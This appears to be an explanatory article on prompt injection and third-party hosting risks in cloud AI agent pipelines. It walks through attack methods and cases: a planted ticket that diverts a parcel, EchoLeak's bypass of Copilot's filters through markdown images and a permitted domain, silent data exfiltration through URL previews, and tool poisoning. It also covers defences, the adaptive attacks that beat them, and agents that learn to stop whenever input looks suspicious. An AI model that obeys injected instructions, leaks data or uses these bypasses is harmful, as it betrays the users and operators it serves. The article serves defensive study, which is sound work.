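# Prompt injection and third-party hosting risks in cloud-based AI agent pipelines

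## How a cloud-hosted agent pipeline works and whom it trusts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Most companies write the software around the model but rent the model itself from a firm that hosts it. They let the agent read emails, web pages or support tickets that outsiders wrote. Some also connect several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Such a chain, called a cloud-hosted agent pipeline, has two broad kinds of security problem. People who control text that an agent reads can try to use it to steer the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. The companies that host the model, or carry messages to and from it, can also read or change what passes through their machines.

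Prompt injection and third-party hosting risks both concern more than the model. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define a system based on a large language model (LLM) as the model plus the interfaces, databases and processing modules around it. They argue that a security assessment must cover weaknesses in all these parts.

### One ticket, from inbox to database

Suppose a retailer runs its customer support with three agents. A triage agent reads incoming tickets. A records agent can edit the customer database. An orchestrator, which some platforms call a supervisor, divides each job, assigns the parts to the other two and combines their results. All three use the same hosted model through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more model hosts and relays the answers. A support employee asks the orchestrator to clear the overnight queue. The queue contains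 one ticket, from a customer who has moved and gives a new delivery address.

The orchestrator's software first assembles a context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it answers. The window begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for the agent, followed by descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request. The software may also add the best matches from a search of the company's documents (retrieval) and notes that the agent saved on earlier runs (memory). OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the window's limit as the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that one call can use for input and output together.

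The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software run a function. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Some tools run in the developer's application, and others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. Either way, the result goes back into the context and the software calls the model again. This agent loop continues until the task is complete.

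For the change of address, the orchestrator's first model call might assign the ticket to the triage agent, which makes one call to request the ticket and another to summarise it. The orchestrator reads the summary and, in its second call, passes the address change to the records agent. The records agent makes three calls, one each to look up the customer, write the new address and report back. A last orchestrator call composes the reply to the employee. This small edit takes eight model calls, all of which go through the router and carry the calling agent's context up to that point. Longer jobs take far more, and OpenAI mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

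The customer's words enter only the triage agent's context, but text derived from them reaches the orchestrator and then the records agent. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six routes by which outside content gets into an agent's context: tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of task) and messages from other agents. A developer cannot simply close these routes, because much useful work depends on them. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and only the bill contains the amount and the account. The retailer is in the same position, because the new address appears only in the ticket.

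Software outside the model determines whether the address actually changes. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) has one component decide to request an action and another authorise and execute it. When one agent delegates to another, the executing component should check the authority again, because circumstances may have changed since the original request. The paper cautions that this separation is only logical until the components also have separate credentials and privileges. On a cloud platform, those privileges belong to a service account, the identity under which a piece of software acts. If the records agent's service account can edit every customer's row, the database will accept an edit to any of them, regardless of who prompted it.

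### How tools and agents connect

Developers used to write a separate connector for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces those connectors with one format. In July, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application that runs the agent, called the host, creates a client for each tool supplier. Each client talks to exactly one server, which offers the tools. A call includes the tool's name and arguments. For example, the sample in the July release notes calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

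The host keeps the full conversation. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol architecture documentation, servers receive only the context they need and are isolated from one another. So the firm behind the retailer's address-lookup tool need not see the rest of the ticket. The isolation is much weaker for what servers send back, because results from every server end up together in the host's context. The servers also write the descriptions the model uses to choose a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, its supplier's notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. It only recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, so a developer can leave this out and still comply.

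The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, defines how agents hand work to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file that identifies an agent and states what it can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working or completed. Messages carry text or data between the agents, and an Artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A assumes that the receiving agent is opaque, so the caller does not learn its tools, memory, model or plan. If the retailer's orchestrator delegated address checks to a delivery company's agent, it would receive an Artifact but would not see what that agent had read while doing the checks.

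### Who runs which part

The retailer, as the developer, writes the system prompts and the code that assembles each context. A cloud platform runs that code, stores the database and issues the service accounts. It may also host tools, as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore does with MCP servers. The provider runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The router's operator relays traffic between the retailer and the provider. Tool suppliers run any MCP servers the retailer did not write, and customers, whom nobody has vetted, supply the tickets. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud platform often sells model access as well.

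The way the retailer reaches the model determines how much it must trust without being able to check. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, distinguishes several arrangements. With a public API (application programming interface, the channel through which software sends its requests), the provider controls the model and the servers, and the customer sees only the interface. In a dedicated or private deployment, which banks, hospitals and governments often choose, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. When the customer uses a router, the router's operator claims that the answers come from a particular provider's model, but the customer cannot verify this without additional mechanisms. The review also describes decentralised deployments,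 in which parts of one model run on different parties' machines.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists four benefits of routers for developers: one place to manage access keys, a choice of models behind a single interface, lower cost, and a fallback when a provider fails. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, add convenient payment and access to models that providers do not offer in the customer's region. In exchange, the customer accepts an intermediary that decrypts each request before forwarding it over a second encrypted connection. A request may also pass through more than one router, and Wu and colleagues point out that the customer may not be able to tell from a bad response which router caused the problem.

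### Layers, boundaries and adversaries

Zhou and colleagues divide the pipeline into five layers, the first three of which the provider operates. Model supply covers training data, weights and customised versions of a model. The inference runtime executes requests, usually from many customers at once on shared hardware. The interface authenticates callers, enforces limits and meters usage for billing. The fourth layer, context assembly, belongs to the developer and holds the system prompts, retrieval, memory and agent loop. The last layer is output, which includes the answers people see and the actions tools perform, such as changing the row in the retailer's database.

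A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. Zhou and colleagues draw five:

- **Client and interface.** Prompts go in; answers come out, along with side information such as response times.
- **Tenant and tenant.** Customers of one provider share a runtime, so one customer's requests can affect how quickly another's finish.
- **Inside the context.** The developer's system prompt should outrank the user's input, which should outrank content from third parties.
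- **Customer and provider.** The customer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. Routers belong on the far side of this boundary.
- **Supply chain.** The provider depends on outside suppliers of training data, model files and software libraries.

They then define six classes of adversary by what each can reach. The examples in the last column apply their classes to the retailer.

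| Adversary | Access | Boundary it crosses | In the ticket pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends prompts and reads answers | Client and interface; inside the context | An employee who tries to override the system prompt |
| Customisation user | Uploads examples to the provider's fine-tuning service | Client and interface | A contractor who plants a hidden behaviour in a model tuned for triage |
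| Content injector | Controls web pages, documents, emails or tool results | Inside the context | A customer who writes instructions into a ticket |
| Side-channel observer | Times shared servers or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant and tenant; client and interface | Another customer of the same provider |
| Provider or intermediary | Sees prompts, outputs and serving settings | Customer and provider | The router's operator |
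| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or loading software | Supply chain | The author of a tampered library that the provider installs |

The classes are unranked, and one party can belong to several. Attacks on different boundaries can also hit the same service. Zhou and colleagues sketch an application that reads web pages and reaches its model through an intermediary. Instructions on a web page enter the context, and the agent loop sends that context to the attacker. Another tenant recovers the system prompt from timing, and the intermediary swaps in a cheaper model while overcounting tokens. None of the 120 studies evaluates how defences at different layers work together.

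The provider or intermediary is the adversary in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, since most work on models assumes that whoever serves them can be trusted. A retailer that does not want to assume this needs evidence it can check, and the proposals for such evidence rely on a few standard tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message, and any change to the data gives, for practical purposes, a different hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given piece of data and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed that data and that nobody has altered it since.

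A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it, even from the machine's administrator. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running there, typically including a hash of that software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies both to routers in a design called AEGIS, where only the sealed area handles unencrypted text. However, Zhou and colleagues note that a customer can neither switch on such an environment at a provider nor verify its attestation unless the provider allows it.

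### The boundary inside the context

Someone can install a check at most of these boundaries. For example, a gateway can reject an unknown key at the interface, and a provider can give each tenant a separate cache. But Zhou and colleagues find that current models have no enforcement point inside the context. The system prompt, the employee's request and the customer's ticket are all tokens in one sequence, and prompt injection exploits this.

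In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The records agent could become one because it has write access to the database.

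Models do treat the parts of a context differently. The software tags each part as system, user or tool text, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how providers train models to prefer the higher-ranking roles. Ordinary training conversations reinforce this preference because their replies almost always follow the system prompt. But the preference is learned and can fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models distinguish roles internally, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers trained the probes on identical text wrapped in different role tags. Across four model architectures, the style of a passage determined which role the model perceived, and the tag's influence vanished as processing went on. A model may therefore perceive a ticket written in the style of a system prompt as a system prompt, regardless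 of its tag.

Better training might narrow the gap. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues formally that training cannot guarantee separation in a model that meets three conditions: trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal representation, the model has no mechanism for keeping them apart that is beyond the control of the text's author, and the output of that shared process controls actions. Role tags do not count as such a mechanism because they are either positional signals or tokens that an attacker can forge. The theorem does not cover designs that process the two kinds of text in separate encoders and let them interact only through a restricted interface. With the models now on sale, a developer who wants a hard boundary has to build it into the surrounding software. The retailer could put it in the code between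 the records agent's tool call and the database.

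## How instructions hidden in outside data take over an agent

The first prompt injections came from users. In September 2022, people found they could tell a chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison named the technique after SQL injection. The indirect form dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They planted instructions in web pages, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when it read those pages for a user. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that this makes the user the victim instead of the attacker. The indirect form also takes the attacker little effort, because one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

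### From a planted paragraph to a changed database

Suppose someone wants to receive another customer's parcels from the retailer. They file a support ticket asking to change their own delivery address. Below the request, they add a paragraph written like an internal note, in which they claim that the delivery address on the victim's account must be changed to the same one.

An employee unknowingly triggers the attack by asking the orchestrator to clear the overnight queue. The triage agent fetches the ticket, which puts the attacker's paragraph in the context window alongside the developer's instructions. If the model mistakes the paragraph for a genuine note, its summary lists two address changes instead of one. The orchestrator passes both to the records agent, which calls the database twice. The database accepts the second call because it is as well formed as the first and the service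 account is allowed to edit any row. The employee reads that the queue is clear, and the victim's next parcel goes to the attacker.

The attacker did nothing after filing the ticket. The retailer's own software fetched the text, assembled the context and edited the row, so a check on who is calling the database finds only the records agent, which is authorized to call it. The attack can still fail if a spam filter discards the ticket, the model flags the paragraph as suspicious, or code in front of the database refuses to edit an account that does not belong to the ticket's sender.

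Liu, Jia and colleagues formally define prompt injection in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023). An application has a target task, made up of an instruction *s* and data *x*, which it joins and sends to the model as *s* + *x*. The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*. A prompt injection attack replaces *x* with altered data, *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*), so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. For the triage agent, *s* is the instruction to summarise the requested change, and *x* is the legitimate part of the ticket. The instruction to move the second account is *s′*, and the account number and new address are *x′*.

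Under this definition the attacker never touches *s*, so making the system prompt tamper-proof does not help. Only the task the application ends up doing matters, not the wording of the planted text, so a polite business memo can be an attack and an article that quotes famous injections can be harmless. The definition fits agents less well when it says the injected task replaces the target task. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed will let the agent finish the original job too, as happened with the ticket, where the first address change also went through.

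### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can generally steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attacker needs the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, and the private data to have something worth taking. If the agent can't communicate externally, the data stays with a user who was already allowed to see it.

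The retailer's pipeline meets the first two conditions. The triage agent reads tickets from strangers, the records agent reads the customer database, and the orchestrator passes messages between them. But the final answer goes to an employee, so a ticket asking for other customers' addresses would show them only to that employee. If the retailer let the orchestrator email replies to customers, the same ticket could cause the addresses to be sent to the person who wrote it.

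The route by which stolen data leaves a system can also be hard to notice. In ForcedLeak, an attack included in Brodt and colleagues' survey, the planted text arrived through a public sales-enquiry form that Salesforce's Agentforce agents read. The software trusted a fixed list of web domains, but one of them had expired, so anyone could buy it for $5 and collect the customer data sent there.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a design rule under which an agent that works without human approval may meet at most two of the three conditions, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A developer who applied the rule to each of the retailer's agents separately might pass them all, even with email replies switched on, because only the pipeline as a whole meets all three conditions.

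Data theft requires all three conditions, but other kinds of harm require fewer. Diverting the parcel required only untrusted content and permission to edit a row. An agent that can delete files or make payments is exposed in the same way, even if it has no access to private data.

### Where the text gets in

Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in front of an agent that reads the inbox. Text can also arrive through calendar invitations and public forms. The sender cannot choose when the agent will read it, because it stays in storage until a search ranks it as relevant to a request. To work around this, an attacker can plant text that covers likely topics or make the instruction conditional. In some demonstrations, the planted instruction was to act only when the user next said something common, such as "thank you". Brodt and colleagues explain that this gets around designs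 in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted data, because the user's next message starts a new plan with the instruction already in the context.

Documents and web pages can also carry hidden instructions, which reach the agent only when it opens them. An attacker can hide text from people by making it the same colour as the background, or by using Unicode characters that a screen does not display but a model still reads. Images and audio can carry instructions too, if the model accepts those formats. Attackers can also use web metadata, such as a page's title and the short description that appears in link previews, because many agents read it automatically and few people look at it.

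An MCP server's supplier writes its tool descriptions, which enter the context before the agent has done anything. In tool poisoning, the supplier adds instructions to a description. These can affect how the agent uses its other tools, even if it never calls the poisoned one. For example, the supplier of the retailer's address-lookup tool might write in its description that every lookup must include the customer's full record. A model that complied would then pass the record to the tool as an argument. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated in April 2025 that a malicious MCP server could take users' conversation histories. An attacker must become a supplier or break into one, which is harder than sending an email, but the instructions are then present in every session for as long as the server stays connected.

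A malicious server can carry out an attack without fooling the model. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. The attack was in the program's code, so a developer who checked only the tool descriptions would have missed it.

Most planted text stops working when the agent no longer retrieves it, but text in an agent's long-term memory returns in every session, whatever the topic. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in September 2024 with an attack he named SpAIware. A web page caused ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions as a memory, and later conversations leaked to the attacker. Deleting the page would not have stopped the leak. Configuration files pose a similar risk for coding assistants, which load them at startup.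 CurXecute, an attack on the coding assistant Cursor, began with a Slack or GitHub message. Brodt and colleagues put it in the same class of persistence as poisoned memories.

### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. Microsoft had installed several safeguards against this, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the researchers got past each one.

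The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and it passed the classifier that screened incoming text for injection attempts. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so that Copilot's answer would not reveal its source. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, its search added both the email and confidential documents to the context. The model followed the planted request and wrote sensitive details into a web address in its answer.

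The filter that was supposed to remove external links from Copilot's answers missed links whose address appears separately at the end. Markdown, the formatting notation that Copilot uses, allows links to be written this way. The employee would still have had to click such a link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead. The application loads images automatically, and the request for the image would carry the data in its address.

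The last safeguard was a list of domains from which the application could load images. The attacker's server was not on it, but a Microsoft Teams preview service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. It fetched the attacker's address, and the data left through Microsoft's infrastructure.

Copilot could not send emails, but the attack got data out through the routine display of a picture, a route that a list of Copilot's tools would not have shown. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not need to open the email or follow a link, although the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

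Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, referring to the product rather than to criminal use.

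A later demonstration, ShadowLeak, applied the same idea to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, add it to a web address, and visit that address. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every controlled test. The request came from ChatGPT's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring software might have no record of it.

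### Leaks that do not show in the answer

The data stolen in the EchoLeak attack appeared in Copilot's answer, in the address of a broken-looking image. An agent that can make web requests itself may leak data without leaving any trace in its answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with an agent that previews web addresses. Many assistants automatically fetch the title, description and text of any page a user mentions and add them to the context. The paper calls an attack through such a preview implicit prompt injection, a subclass of indirect prompt injection in which the user neither requests nor sees the poisoned text.

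The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their own machines and placed a made-up secret in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The researchers planted an instruction in the page's title, metadata, body or link text, telling the agent to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They delivered the page directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. A server acting as the attacker's recorded every request it received, so the researchers could detect leaks directly instead of inferring them from the model's output.

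The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary answer that gave no sign of the leak.

Where the instruction was placed made almost no difference when the agent had to send only one request, which it did in 238 of 240 runs. When it had to split the secret across several requests, the number fell to 185 of 240. These counts show only that a request arrived, so the attacker may not have received every piece of a split secret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the number fell because the longer instructions competed with the rest of the page and each additional call gave the model another chance to fail. But splitting also made the leak harder to detect. The first request contained sensitive data in 26% of runs, down from 97%.

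Lan and colleagues also compared defences, running each 30 times. A system prompt that forbade the agent to follow instructions from the web reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Tags marking the page as untrusted had no effect. A list of permitted domains, enforced by software when the agent made its request, stopped every leak. But the attacker's domain in this test was not on the list, whereas EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both sent data out through permitted domains.

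These rates do not carry over to commercial agents because the secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal, and the only model tested was a small one from 2024. Lan and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because their planted texts were blunt. They also argue that models which follow instructions better might be more vulnerable, but they did not test any. Developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions, with partial success. Checking an agent's answers misses data that leaves in a tool call, and this result depends less on the model than the others do.

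### The promptware kill chain

In all these leaks, the agent reads a text and sends data out. Other attacks go through more steps, and Brodt and colleagues argue that the name "prompt injection" obscures this. They propose the term "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They describe how such attacks develop by adapting the kill chain, a model security teams use to divide an intrusion into stages.

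| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | EchoLeak's email |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it was trained or told to refuse (jailbreaking) | Role-play in the Morris II email worm, 2024 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which tools and data are within reach | A 2024 demonstration that went on to modify database tables |
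| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | SpAIware's poisoned memory |
| Command and control | The attacker can send the agent new instructions | ZombAI, 2024, in which ChatGPT kept fetching commands from GitHub |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | Morris II copying itself into outgoing emails |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result they wanted | Control of smart-home devices through Google Assistant, 2025 |

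Attackers can study the target after breaking in, rather than before as in a conventional intrusion, by planting text that prompts the model to describe its surroundings. This is useful when an attacker plants text in a web page without knowing what kind of agent will read it. Attackers can also skip stages. The retailer's ticket needed no jailbreak because the records agent routinely changes addresses. Command and control is more demanding because it requires both persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data from the internet.

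Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three attack stages. Seven of the 12 cases from 2024 had four or more, as did 15 of the 21 since then. That makes 22, though the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one". No case had more than five stages. In the most recent group, 12 attacks persisted and 8 spread. Only two of the 36 cases achieved command and control through prompts alone. Several others used an injection to run code on the victim's machine and then installed conventional malware.

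The number of stages has grown partly because agents can now do more. A chatbot without memory or tools offers an attacker little to build on. But the survey covers prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers and security firms, who have reason to publish something more elaborate than the last one. It is therefore good evidence of what is possible but poor evidence of how often criminals do it. Even the case it describes as the first real financial loss, in which someone persuaded the Freysa agent to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency in 2024, was a direct injection in a public contest.

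### What real attackers have done

Planted instructions are now easy to find on the public web. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. The researchers searched for typical injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the purpose of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the matches came from articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks, efforts to promote a business in AI answers, and notices meant to keep agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files.

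Google also found that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it does not give the counts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* bases its headline on the Google report and another by the security firm Forcepoint. Google described the activity as limited in sophistication, though it expected both scale and sophistication to grow. Google's search left out most social media and could miss unusual wording.

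*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from live websites and lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected instructions. One page contained instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another, an advertisement for a scam product, contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The most common aim was to make an agent produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%).

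These percentages classify what the hidden instructions were written to do, whether or not any agent obeyed. Unit 42 counts a single hidden line telling an agent to delete its database as attempted data destruction and rates it critical. It knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the advertisement had worked on a deployed ad reviewer. So the two reports differ more in how they describe their findings than in what they found.

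Some newer attempts have a clearer criminal purpose. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious websites that impersonate legitimate services and contain text aimed at the AI agents that visit them. According to SC Media's summary of the research, one operator had ten code repositories tied to such sites, which tried to get agents to make small payments, for instance to settle a supposed copyright dispute. A second campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and tried to make AI models treat the fake site as genuine, but SC Media reports that it failed.

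Criminals have also begun to trade in the technique. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that people on closed forums were developing and advertising injection tools, including some that use calendar invitations. These advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work.

The strongest evidence of actual harm comes from an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, someone published a tampered version of its command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate agent with full access to the machine. The intruder used a compromised publishing token, according to Cline's security advisory, which the AI Incident Database lists.

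*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, examines how the intruder got the token. Cline had an agent, built on Claude, that sorted the problem reports people filed on GitHub, much as the retailer's triage agent sorts tickets. The security researcher Adnan Khan had found that text in a report could take control of the agent, and he tested the attack on a copy of the project. According to the investigation, someone noticed his test before he published his findings and used the same weakness against the real project. The attacker obtained secrets from Cline's automated build system through the triage agent's workflow, which ultimately allowed the attacker to publish the package. The advisory confirms that the token was compromised, but the link to prompt injection depends on the investigators' reconstruction.

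The number of affected machines could be well below the 4,000 reported in headlines. That figure goes back to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a grith.ai blog post that the news site LWN relayed. The post counts approximately 4,000 downloads over eight hours, but some may have come from automated systems or from developers downloading the same package several times.

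## Training and filtering models to ignore injected instructions

To defend against prompt injection, a provider can train a model to disregard instructions in outside data. A developer can mark that data so the model recognises it, or have a second model screen it first. These are in-band defences, meaning they rely on a model to distinguish instructions from data. They fit into an existing pipeline with little redesign, and recent models resist injection far better than early ones did. But researchers who design attacks for a particular defence have usually defeated it.

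### How the defences work

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, trains a model to rank the system prompt, user request and tool results in that order. The model trains on conversations in which lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking text, and learns to answer as if the conflicting instruction were absent. It still follows harmless requests, such as a user asking for a reply in Spanish. In the retailer's pipeline, the attacker's paragraph arrives in a tool result, so the model should ignore its instructions. But the model has to recognise where the paragraph came from, and the role-confusion experiments found that it can judge this by the passage's style instead of its tag.

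StruQ, another method from 2024, puts the instruction and the data in separate fields. Software wraps each field in reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the start of a new instruction. The model then trains on examples with an injected instruction in the data field. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the input is *s* + *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*), but the target is still the correct answer to *s* + *x*. SecAlign uses similar inputs with two answers each, one that follows *s* and one that follows *s′*, and trains the model to make the first more probable relative to the second. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that both methods take their training injections from templates or hand-written examples.

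A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can use spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024 and which only changes the prompt. The simplest version puts delimiters around outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. A second version inserts a special character between the words of the outside text, so that every part of it looks different from a real instruction. A third encodes the text, for example in Base64, and the model must decode it to use the content. *IterInject* (2026) lists delimiters among the standard defences, along with repeating the user's instruction after every tool call. Delimiters alone can be weak. In tests by Lan and colleagues, tags marking a page as untrusted did not reduce leaks.

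A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags likely injections before the agent sees them. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on labelled examples, and others are general-purpose language models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text contains an attack. Cloud platforms also sell detectors, for instance as part of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Because real attacks are rare, most of the text a detector flags can be harmless. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 contains an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate tickets. Even if it catches every attack, it will flag about 100 honest customers for each attacker, and someone at the retailer will have to read those tickets or throw them away.

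An agent that discards any data containing an injection may be unable to finish the user's task. A model can refuse a jailbreak because the user is asking for something harmful, but an injection arrives in a harmless user's data, so the agent should ignore it and finish the task with the rest of the data. He et al. warn that an agent whose training rewards only the final outcome can learn to stop whenever something looks suspicious, which lowers the attack success rate but also makes the agent less useful.

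### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Many of these defences appeared to work very well in their designers' tests, which usually used a fixed list of attacks written without the new defence in mind. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of the defence. To get past a detector, for example, the attacker searches for wording for the planted text that makes the detector answer "No" and also makes the agent comply.

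In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against eight defences and two types of agent. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in every case, a higher rate than ordinary attacks had achieved against undefended agents. Because the adaptive attacks were stronger than the ordinary ones, the higher rates do not mean that the defences made the agents weaker.

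In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. They used automated optimisation and human attackers, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Both sets of numbers can be correct because they measure different things. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures their average success rate, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can look outside the list. A defence that has learned to spot familiar phrases can therefore score almost perfectly and still fail as soon as someone rephrases the request. Researchers also tend to test defences in the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they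 evaluate attacks there.

Adaptive tests are best read as showing what a patient attacker with a good copy of the target could achieve. Some of the strongest methods use one model to rewrite the injection and another to score how close the agent came to obeying it, over hundreds of attempts on the same task. In the tests by He and colleagues, the attacker can observe everything the agent does in response. One objection is that such tests give the attacker too much, since someone filing tickets with the retailer would see only whether the parcel arrived. But that person could rent the same model, guess at the system prompt and practise on that copy.

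### More training attacks, weaker defence

Developers can use adaptive attacks to improve a model. They run an automated attacker against it, keep every injection that works, and train the model to resist those injections. An attacker with more successes does not always produce a better-defended model, as He and colleagues found.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test of two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith had a success rate of 68.75% and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer had a success rate of 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. The strongest attack hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and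 the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 11 (27.5%).

He et al. attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, in which an attack tool finds one trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, and keeps using it. Both tools encourage variety by rewarding differences in wording, but RL-Hammer could earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist few other attacks.

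The comparison is small. The two copies differed by only eight tasks, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. Repetition may not fully explain the result, since both collections stopped adding much variety early in training. Still, the finding undermines a common sales claim, that an agent has trained on thousands of successful attacks, because the total doesn't show how many different attacks there were.

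PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy, then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public test of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks across the three models tested. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after training, up from 61.86%, so the training did not make it overcautious.

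### How well current models resist

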